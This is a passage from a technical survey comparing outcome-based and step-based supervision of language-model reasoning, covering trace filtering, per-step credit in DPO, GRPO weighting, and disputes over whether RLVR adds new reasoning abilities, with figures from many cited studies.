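With majority voting, the model trained on its own traces with correct answers solved nearly as many problems as the model trained on human solutions, but its traces were wrong much more often. The two models' training traces differed in who wrote them as well as how they were selected, so the filter alone does not explain the gap. The two models that trained only on their own traces and used the outcome reward model at test time allow a cleaner comparison. Selecting the training traces by reward-model score instead of by answer cut final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8% and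 trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

The outcome reward model improved the steps even though it was trained only on answers. Its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so the reward model became a rough filter for bad steps. They warn that this may not hold in subjects other than mathematics, where wrong steps lead to right answers more often.

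The trace error rates are also noisy. If an error counts only when both annotators marked it, the 12.4% falls to 2.1% and the 5.5% to 2.6%, which removes the difference. Some errors were only bad explanations of correct calculations. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12 masks in two days, but explained the second step by saying "there are 2 days in a day". A student could still learn the right calculation from that trace.

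For models first trained on human solutions, the method of selecting further traces made little difference to trace error, which ranged from 3.4% to 3.8%. Better steps also didn't clearly help on other problems. When the researchers tested their models on pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder dataset, every model got 60–70% of them wrong, with no clear trend by type of feedback.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback, but it varied the training of the reward model, not the solver. In its controlled experiment, small reward models were trained on the same solutions with different labels, and each then picked the best of 500 solutions to each test problem. Training on labels for each step worked best, followed by training on a single label for the whole solution, then training on a check of the final answer. The same large process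 reward model supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. The whole-solution labels probably beat the answer check because they could mark a solution as wrong when it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The step labels also gave the position of the first mistake.

Larger reward models from the same project also performed differently on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, however, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

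### Quality against quantity

A step filter leaves fewer traces than an outcome filter applied to the same pool, and losing those traces can hurt more than the better quality helps. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) measured both effects in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. Their teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, wrote one trace for each of 258 multiple-choice questions about dates and answered 170 correctly. The researchers read those 170 traces and found sound reasoning in 123. They then trained smaller GPT-3 models on all 170 traces, on the 123 sound ones, or on a random 123 of the 170.

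| Training traces | Accuracy, 1.3-billion-parameter student | Accuracy, 6.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 with correct answers | 38.7% | 60.4% |
| The 123 with sound reasoning | 28.8% | 55.0% |
| A random 123 of the 170 | 18.9% | 50.5% |

When the training sets were the same size, the larger student scored 4.5 points higher with the sound traces, and the smaller one scored 9.9 points higher. But the full set beat the sound traces by 5.4 and 9.9 points, respectively. Ho and colleagues give these ranges in their text as 5–8 and 5–11 points. The test had only 111 questions, so the larger student's gaps amount to five and six questions. A still smaller student, with 0.3 billion parameters, scored 17.1% with every training set, about the same as random guessing.

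Each question had one trace, so dropping 47 traces also removed 47 questions from the training set. Many of the questions share templates, and when Ho and colleagues kept the test templates out of the training set, the larger student's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 49.1%. The extra 47 traces may therefore have helped partly by covering templates that reappeared in the test, even where the reasoning in the traces was wrong. Ho and colleagues did not repeat the filter comparison with the templates separated, so their result does not show which filter better teaches a general procedure.

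A developer who selects traces by the quality of their steps can avoid ending up with a smaller training set by sampling more. The teacher produced 123 sound traces in 258 attempts, so at the same rate it would have needed about 357 attempts to produce 170. That is about 100 more attempts to generate and check. But this only works on problems that the model can sometimes solve soundly. On the hardest problems, where every attempt is unsound, more sampling can only fill gaps in the training set with flawed traces that reach the right answer. If 2% of attempts do so, the chance that at least one passes an outcome filter is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls this effect of heavy sampling a "probability amplifier".

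Outcome filters can also discard too much. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 with correct answers. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites s1 and LIMO, two small datasets whose makers chose problems and traces for quality, difficulty and diversity. Their success shows that a small dataset can be enough, but we can't tell how much sound steps contributed because the makers selected for several things at once.

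### Where answers can be guessed

A step filter has the most to remove when unsound traces often reach the right answer, as they do on true/false questions. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), using a set of logic puzzles called PrOntoQA. Each puzzle gives a list of rules, often about invented things ("Every wumpus is feisty"), and asks whether a statement is true or false.

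The researchers built a tool called LogicGuide, which connects a language model to a theorem-proving program.

1. The model restates the puzzle's assumptions and the question in formal notation.
2. When it wants to draw a conclusion, the program lists everything that follows from the assumptions in one step. From "Sam is a dog" and "Every dog is a mammal", it would list "Sam is a mammal".
3. The model can write only a conclusion from the list. It then continues in ordinary English until it is ready for the next one.

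This guarantees that each formal step follows from the assumptions as the model wrote them, but not that the model translated the puzzle correctly. When it translated a puzzle incorrectly, it usually couldn't reach any conclusion, and it formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

Poesia and colleagues then ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B, sampling 200 puzzles per round. Training on every trace with a correct answer brought no meaningful improvement without the guide, but raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round when the guide was used. When they kept only certified traces, whose answers the formal steps had proved, accuracy rose as high as 86%.

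The guide changes both how the model writes traces and which ones pass, so comparing guided with unguided training tests both changes together. Comparing training on all correct guided traces with training on only the certified ones comes closer to testing the filter alone. A guided model sometimes made a few valid inferences and then guessed. If it guessed right, the outcome filter kept the trace, but the certificate requirement removed it. In the first round, the certificate requirement therefore left no more traces than the outcome filter did, yet the student trained on them did better.

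To test whether the benefit extended beyond puzzles, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, written either with or without the guide. They then tested it without the guide on ReClor, a set of four-option reasoning questions from exams such as the LSAT. The original model scored 52.5%, the one trained on unguided solutions 58.3% and the one trained on guided solutions 65%. The two training sets were the same size, so quantity cannot explain the difference between the fine-tuned models. Both wrote in a similar, shorter style than the original, so a change of style might explain much of the gain from unguided solutions but is less likely to explain the further gain from guided ones. This is some evidence that sound traces teach habits that carry over to new material. However, the experiment compared two ways of writing solutions, and the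 researchers do not say that they kept only certified ones.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for step filtering when training a verifier, a model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem, reasons about each step and labels it correct or incorrect. For training data, they had a larger model write checks of solutions whose steps people had already labelled. An outcome filter kept 128,000 checks that reached the correct final verdict on the solution's answer. A step filter kept 65,000 checks that matched the human label on every step.

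The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set to produce a verifier, then used each verifier to guide a separate model's search for solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500. The verifier trained on step-filtered checks led to substantially better results, though it had seen about half as much data. This result is about training a verifier, not a solver. An outcome filter would do badly here because the final verdict has only two values, so a careless check passes about half the time. Random guesses would match the human labels on every step of a six-step solution only once in 64 attempts.

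This step filter is an outcome filter applied several times. It only compares the verdicts with the human labels, not the reasoning behind them, and Khalifa and colleagues note that some spurious checks may remain. Judging the reasoning directly is harder. Another way to make guessing less likely to succeed is to ask for more intermediate results that a program can compare with known values.

Multiple-choice questions in medicine have the same weakness. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that after student models trained on a teacher's medical traces, factual errors became more common in every kind of reasoning step, by about 16 to 20 percentage points for most kinds. A trace can wrongly rule out one disease and still end at the right option, because the false claim was about an option that was wrong anyway or later steps made up for it.

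When the judge makes mistakes, filtering by steps is even less useful for questions whose answers are hard to guess. The judge that Mang and colleagues used flagged 97% of flawed solutions but also 17% of sound ones. Suppose it is applied to 1,000 traces that have passed an outcome filter. On true/false questions where half the attempts are sound, about 333 of these traces are flawed. The judge removes about 323 of them and 113 sound traces, which reduces the flawed share from 33% to about 2%. On numeric problems where only 2% of the kept traces are flawed, it removes about 19 flawed traces and 167 sound ones, so the student loses nearly a fifth of its data for very little gain in quality.

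### Credit for individual steps

A filter that keeps or drops whole traces gives every step in a kept trace the same weight. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied what goes wrong when some of those steps are bad, and how to weight each step separately. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the problems and solutions. The fine-tuned models then wrote their own solutions, and the researchers trained on those with correct answers.

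At first, training the students on their own correct traces gave the same accuracy as doubling the number of problems with GPT-4 and Gemini solutions. But when Setlur and colleagues fixed the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and raised the number of these traces from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy stopped improving (flat scaling), and on GSM8K it fell (inverse scaling).

They attribute this to spurious steps in the extra traces, meaning wrong or irrelevant steps that don't prevent a correct answer. If a spurious step comes just before a valid one, the student learns to associate the two. It still reaches the right answer on the training problem, but the same step may lead it to a wrong answer on a new problem. Imitation learning researchers call this causal confusion.

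Setlur and colleagues tested the explanation by adding more spurious steps. They found steps after which a model usually reached a wrong answer, and inserted them into correct traces that still ended in the right answer. A model trained on these traces did worse than the model that wrote them, and it often produced more such steps. This shows that spurious steps can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that the natural ones caused the flat curve, because the researchers had made them unusually common. Reduced variety is another possible cause, since Yuan and colleagues found little benefit from additional traces that repeated the same equations.

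To give credit to steps, the researchers estimated how each one changes the chance of success. If $y_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a trace on problem $x$, then

$$Q_i = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x,\, y_{1:i}), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

$Q_i$ is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. The researchers estimated it by having a model complete the solution from there repeatedly and checking the answers. In most experiments, they counted a point as successful if the best of five continuations was right, which makes the estimates less noisy. $A_i$ is the step's advantage, or the credit it receives.

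In an example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The trace correctly adds 15 and 30 to get 45. It then says that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, which is wrong and unnecessary. Next it calculates 100 / 2 = 50 and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, 5. Suppose that 80% of continuations succeed before the "200" step, 40% after it, and 90% after the "50" step. The "200" step then gets a credit of −0.4 and the "50" step gets +0.5. With real estimates, Setlur and colleagues found that the "200" step did receive a low value.

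They used these estimates through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of texts and makes one more likely relative to the other. Ordinary DPO pairs a whole correct trace with a whole wrong one, which lowers the probability of everything in the wrong trace, including its good steps. The per-step version cuts the wrong trace off at the first step with the lowest estimated chance of success, so that the contrast ends at the mistake. Setlur and colleagues proved that, with an idealised choice of pairs, this has the same best solution as a weighted form of SFT that maximises the expected value of

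$$\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

Ordinary SFT gives every step a weight of 1. With $\beta$ set to 0.5, the "200" step in Betty's trace would get a weight of about 0.45 and the "50" step about 2.7. Per-step credit is therefore a softer step filter, which can keep the useful parts of a trace and give the rest less weight.

The "eight-fold" improvement in the paper's full title refers to the amount of data, not to accuracy. Per-step DPO reached about the accuracy that SFT on GPT-4 and Gemini solutions would reach with eight times as many synthetic problems. Setlur and colleagues estimated that the SFT error rate falls roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to complete each solution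 many times.

This comparison changes more than the filter, because per-step DPO uses wrong-answer traces that SFT never sees. But ordinary DPO also uses them and did not improve on SFT, so it must matter where in the trace the contrast falls. In a further experiment on MATH, the researchers looked for low-value steps in correct traces and trained the model to avoid them. Errors fell further at every data size, which is fairly direct evidence that some steps in correct traces are worth removing.

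However, a step's credit measures whether it leads to the right answer, not whether it is valid. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4, so the chance of success after that step is 1 and the step gets a high credit. A miracle step that writes down the correct answer with no justification also gets a high credit. The method can catch a step that usually leads to failure, as in Betty's trace, but it rewards an invalid shortcut that happens to give the right answer.

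The estimates can also fail if the model has already learned to rely heavily on a spurious step. If nearly all of its continuations use that step and still reach the right answer, the step looks helpful, and training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure in a simple path-finding task. Per-step DPO helped models with only moderate SFT, but had no effect on one that had trained long enough to memorise the examples.

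Later methods still test a partial solution by completing it. *EntroCoT* (2026) divides each trace into segments and has a small model continue from the end of each one. If the small model's accuracy drops as it is given more of the trace, the filter rejects the trace. Students trained on the remaining traces consistently outperformed students trained on the full dataset. But a trace with an early mistake can pass this filter if later correct text helps the small model recover. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses similar estimates to filter the signal a teacher gives a student on the student's own solutions. Because a few continuations give a noisy estimate, the method merges neighbouring segments with estimated effects in the same direction.

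### Dropping traces that branch too often

The quality of a trace can also refer to how it moves between ideas, as well as whether its steps are valid. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, took about 500,000 mathematics problems and collected a correct trace for each from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on the gpt-oss traces had higher average scores across five tests than those trained on the DeepSeek traces, with a difference of 5.3 points for Qwen3-8B. In the DeepSeek traces, 33% of steps introduced a new idea, compared with 23% in the gpt-oss traces, and one new idea was more likely to follow another before either had been worked out.

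The researchers then filtered the DeepSeek traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". They trained Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share of such steps and, for comparison, on the half with the highest. The model averaged 59.6% with the least-branching half, 56.2% with the most-branching half and 57.4% with the full set. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 59.1%, 52.3% and 54.0%, respectively. The paper's largest reported gain on that test, 5.1 points, is the difference between the least-branching half and the full set.

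The comparison between halves is more informative because both contain the same number of traces. Li and colleagues made nine such equal-sized comparisons, using two student models (one at two context lengths) and three subset sizes. Training on the least-branching traces gave better scores every time, by 1.4 to 5.3 points on average. The comparisons between subsets that differ less are quite convincing too, since two subsets that each contain 90% of the traces must share most of them.

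Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between quality and quantity. Qwen3-8B did best with half the traces, while Qwen2.5-7B did best when they dropped only the most-branching 10%. With the longer context, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% on the full set, 58.5% without the most-branching 10%, and 55.8% on half the set. When they instead dropped the longest 20% of traces, average scores fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so length did not explain the gains.

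Harder problems probably prompt more uses of "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", so the word filter may have changed the mix of problems as well as the style of the traces. A second filter reduces this concern by comparing the number of steps in the two teachers' solutions to the same problem. Removing the 10% of DeepSeek traces with the most steps relative to their counterparts raised average scores by 1.5 to 3.0 points.

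Neither filter checks whether any step is valid, and a discarded idea may be sound. The harm seems to come from the habit of jumping between ideas. On 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek traces was more likely to jump from one new idea to another than the same model trained on gpt-oss traces, and it sometimes returned to ideas it had abandoned. The model had learned a general way of choosing its next step, not just routes to familiar answers, and this affected its work on new problems.

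## Does rewarding only the final answer also improve the steps?

Rewarding only the final answer usually makes sound steps more common, because they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. It does less to remove flawed derivations that reach the right answer, since those earn the same reward as sound ones. In the experiments so far, researchers mostly filtered a fixed collection of traces before training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead filters new attempts as the model changes, so a flawed method that earns a reward on one problem may fail on a later one.

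### How GRPO weights a group of attempts

Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), every token in a rollout gets the same weight, or advantage, which is the number of standard deviations the rollout's reward is above or below the average for that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four attempts are sound and reach the right answer. The other four contain an invalid step, but one of them still reaches the right answer. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

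| Attempts | Number | GRPO weight | Weight when training on correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 4 | +0.77 | 1 |
| Flawed, right answer | 1 | +0.77 | 1 |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 3 | −1.29 | 0 |

The flawed attempt that reaches the correct answer gets the same weight as a sound trace. But the four flawed attempts have an average weight of −0.77, so the update makes flawed attempts less likely overall.

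Training only on correct traces leaves out the three failures, but the two methods are more similar than they look in the table. A model's probabilities for all possible traces add up to 1, so raising the probability of correct traces lowers the total probability of the others. For freshly sampled traces, subtracting the average reward makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts, multiplying the update by about 4.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and by 2 for one it solves half the time.

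### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much these differences matter. They trained two models on problems drawn from a collection of about 860,000 in mathematics, with each model making four new attempts at every problem drawn. Their simplest method, RAFT, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the current model. RAFT++ also adjusts for how far the model has changed since it generated a trace, and limits the size of that adjustment. Reinforce is a plain policy-gradient method with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

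| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ trained only on correct answers and came within a point of GRPO on both models. Reinforce also trained on wrong answers and scored lower than RAFT++. When every attempt at a problem fails, Reinforce lowers the probability of them all, while GRPO gives them zero weight. Removing those problems from Reinforce's training produced the largest improvement in Xiong and colleagues' tests, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. Much of GRPO's lead over Reinforce therefore came from ignoring problems the model never solved.

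Training on failures did seem to help later on. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++'s output had become much less varied, which left it fewer new solutions to find. Yuan and colleagues' largest model had a similar problem, with its correct samples repeating the same few paths. However, Xiong and colleagues measured only final answers, so their comparison does not show which method produces better steps.

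### When a reward for answers favours sound steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out when GRPO should favour sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group, the average weights are

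$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, sound attempts get a positive weight on average and unsound ones a negative weight. In the example above, $p$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, so the average weights are +0.77 and −0.77. The condition can fail on particular problems, such as 16/64, where cancelling the 6s always gives the right answer.

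Even when the condition holds, flawed positives can remain just as common among the correct answers. Suppose training makes all five right-answer traces in the example more likely by the same factor, until the model always reaches the right answer. The share of sound attempts then rises from 50% to 80%, as the theorem predicts. But one in five correct answers still rests on a flawed derivation, the same share as before training. This may be why Ding and colleagues saw the flawed share of correct answers stay near 30% as their model improved, and it suggests why penalising flawed positives directly can help.

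The share of correct answers reached through flawed steps can fall only if what the model learns on one problem affects its behaviour on others. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct and is rewarded, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong and is not rewarded. If the same habit produces both traces, training that makes it rarer on 12/24 also makes it rarer on 16/64.

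Wen and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding only the final answer also improves the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 problems with DAPO, an open training recipe in the style of GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from the start of training. But after 180 training steps, when nearly all attempts at the easier problems reached the right answer, a substantial share of those attempts still contained flawed reasoning. Their models and judge differ from Ding and colleagues', so the two trends are hard to compare directly.

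### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

An outcome reward can also train a model to check steps. In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained verifiers that read a finished solution, write out their thoughts, label each step as valid or invalid, and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The verifier earned a reward only if its verdict was right, whatever its step labels. Fan and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the written thoughts must reveal about the validity of the steps:

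$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

$Z$ is the verifier's thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels and $D$ the true outcome. $R$ is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, and $P_e$ is its rate of wrong verdicts. $I$ measures information and $H$ uncertainty, both in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability $P_e$. In words, the thoughts must carry information about the steps if the outcome is hard to tell at first reading, the verdicts are mostly right, and the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome.

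For example, suppose half of the solutions are right and a first reading gives no clue to which, so $H(D \mid R)$ is 1 bit. A verifier with 10% wrong verdicts loses 0.47 bits. If a solution is right exactly when all its steps are valid, the last term is zero, and the thoughts must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. Now suppose that half of the solutions have only valid steps, and that a fifth of the rest reach the right answer by luck. The first term becomes 0.97 and the last becomes 0.36, so these flawed positives, a tenth of all solutions, lower the bound from 0.53 to 0.14 bits.

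The guarantee is modest even without flawed positives. Half a bit can indicate that a solution probably contains an error without locating it. The bound also applies to a model that judges given solutions rather than one that solves problems. It describes a verifier that already makes few mistakes and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

Fan and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence. They used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. After training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved its score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The improvement depended on writing out thoughts before giving the labels. A related Qwen3 model gained 13.9 points in its first pass through the data when it did this, but only 0.7 when it had to give the labels directly.

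The gains were smaller, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points, when the models judged AI agents' work on practical tasks. An agent can fail because it left something out, even if every step it took was valid, so the outcome is a poorer guide to whether the steps were valid. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also found a shortcut. It quickly became better at predicting whether a solution was right, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse.

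### How much an answer reveals about an early step

Long solutions make it harder to learn about a step from the final answer. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analysed this for any process in which only the end result is checkable, including factory production and chains of reasoning. Suppose that a valid and an invalid version of step $t$ lead to solutions that differ by an amount $\Delta^2$ (a statistical measure of how easy they are to tell apart). If each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference, then at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is left at the final step $H$. Telling the two versions apart with a total error rate of $\epsilon$ then takes at least

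$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final results, a number that grows exponentially with the distance from the end. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps back. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the number of results adds only 6.6 steps when $\eta$ is 0.9. Running many attempts from the same point also has limited value if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones.

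The value of $\eta$ depends on the task. In column addition, a wrong digit usually stays wrong, so $\eta$ is close to 1 and the total is highly informative about every step. When a model corrects its mistakes, good and bad early steps often lead to the same right answer, and $\eta$ is lower. The analysis assumes that $\eta$ is below 1 at every step, and the exponential loss follows only if this is true.

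Pretraining may explain why Fan and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Emadi's analysis. Emadi analyzes a learner that can work out whether a step is valid only from final results. A pretrained verifier can read the step itself and has already learned a lot about valid mathematics, so the reward only has to reinforce checking. This suggests that rewards for answers are better at strengthening knowledge a model already has than at teaching it from scratch.

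### Does RLVR add anything that the base model lacked?

The largest dispute about RLVR is whether it adds abilities or only elicits ones the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

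Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and 821 others from the same source.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
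| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised single-attempt accuracy by about the same amount on both sets, which fits either a general improvement or better use of existing abilities. The next 300 steps raised it by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the others. Most of the later gain was therefore specific to the training problems, which is consistent with memorisation. Meanwhile, the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell on both sets.

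On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. After RLVR, the model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not give it new ones. However, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces continued to outperform its base model by a wide margin as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that a teacher's traces can give a model new solutions.

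Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Suppose a base model makes 1,024 attempts at a problem, and 20 reach the right answer, 2 of them through sound reasoning. A random selection of 128 attempts has a 93% chance of including a right answer but a 23% chance of including a sound solution. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that a judge accepts.

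They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' work. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predates those problems. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

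Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some reasoning by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found the same reversal in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck. Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning therefore cannot explain the whole reversal. In reply, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model whose lead over its base model on recent programming problems persisted at large $k$.

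Checking by hand is not fully reliable either. Yue and colleagues selected one of the base model's solutions as an example of correct reasoning, but it contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

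Wen and colleagues use many more judgments, but these come from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They had it judge each trace several times and tried three rules: accept a trace if any verdict is favourable, if most are, or if all are. Repeated verdicts reduce random errors but not a consistent bias. Errors also matter more as the number of attempts grows. If the judge accepts 10% of flawed positives, a problem with 20 of them has an 88% chance of counting as solved. Such errors would make the base model look better and hide a real gap. But the judge might also reject sound solutions for being untidy, as base models' solutions often are, which would exaggerate the gap.

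The two sets of results are compatible if RLVR mostly makes sound solutions more frequent, including some that the base model produces less than once in a thousand attempts. Neither measure distinguishes such rare solutions from ones the model could never produce. A later study, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), used repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond a base model's reach, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. It reports that this raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that teachers can add solutions that a model's own samples lack.

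### Few problems, wrong labels or no labels

The effect of rewarding answers also depends on the model's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on very few problems, with wrong reference answers, or with none. The table shows results from training on eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, up to the step where the training reward levelled off.

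| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama was the fastest to learn the eight problems and improved least on other problems, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorising. They conclude that a long, slow rise in training reward predicts generalisation. The pattern is not exact, since Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off before Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

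In the next test, the researchers replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong. Llama's test results got worse at 50%, even though its training reward on mathematics hardly changed, so it had learned to give the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones. When the researchers used no reference answers and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own output eventually made performance collapse in every case.

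Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, although Rahman and colleagues had expected models that failed to generalise to write less varied ones. On mathematics, a smaller share of Llama's correct answers had faithful traces, meaning traces whose steps support the final answer. On science and graph problems, faithfulness alone did not separate the models, but the variety among their faithful traces did. A language model judged faithfulness, and a faithful trace can still contain a false step, so these results do not directly measure whether the steps are valid.

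The researchers then tried to fix the problem before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.2-3B base model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces that had passed an outcome filter or only the final written solutions. The model trained on full traces could then improve through RLVR with only eight problems or with majority voting, while the model trained on solutions alone mostly could not. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining before fine-tuning on the traces made the gains larger and extended them to RLVR with 70% wrong labels.

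Training on full traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful, but the traces contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions and encouraged longer answers. The experiment therefore shows that outcome-filtered traces can prepare a model to learn from rewards, but it doesn't show that they do so by making its reasoning more faithful.

### Do rewards for steps repay their cost?

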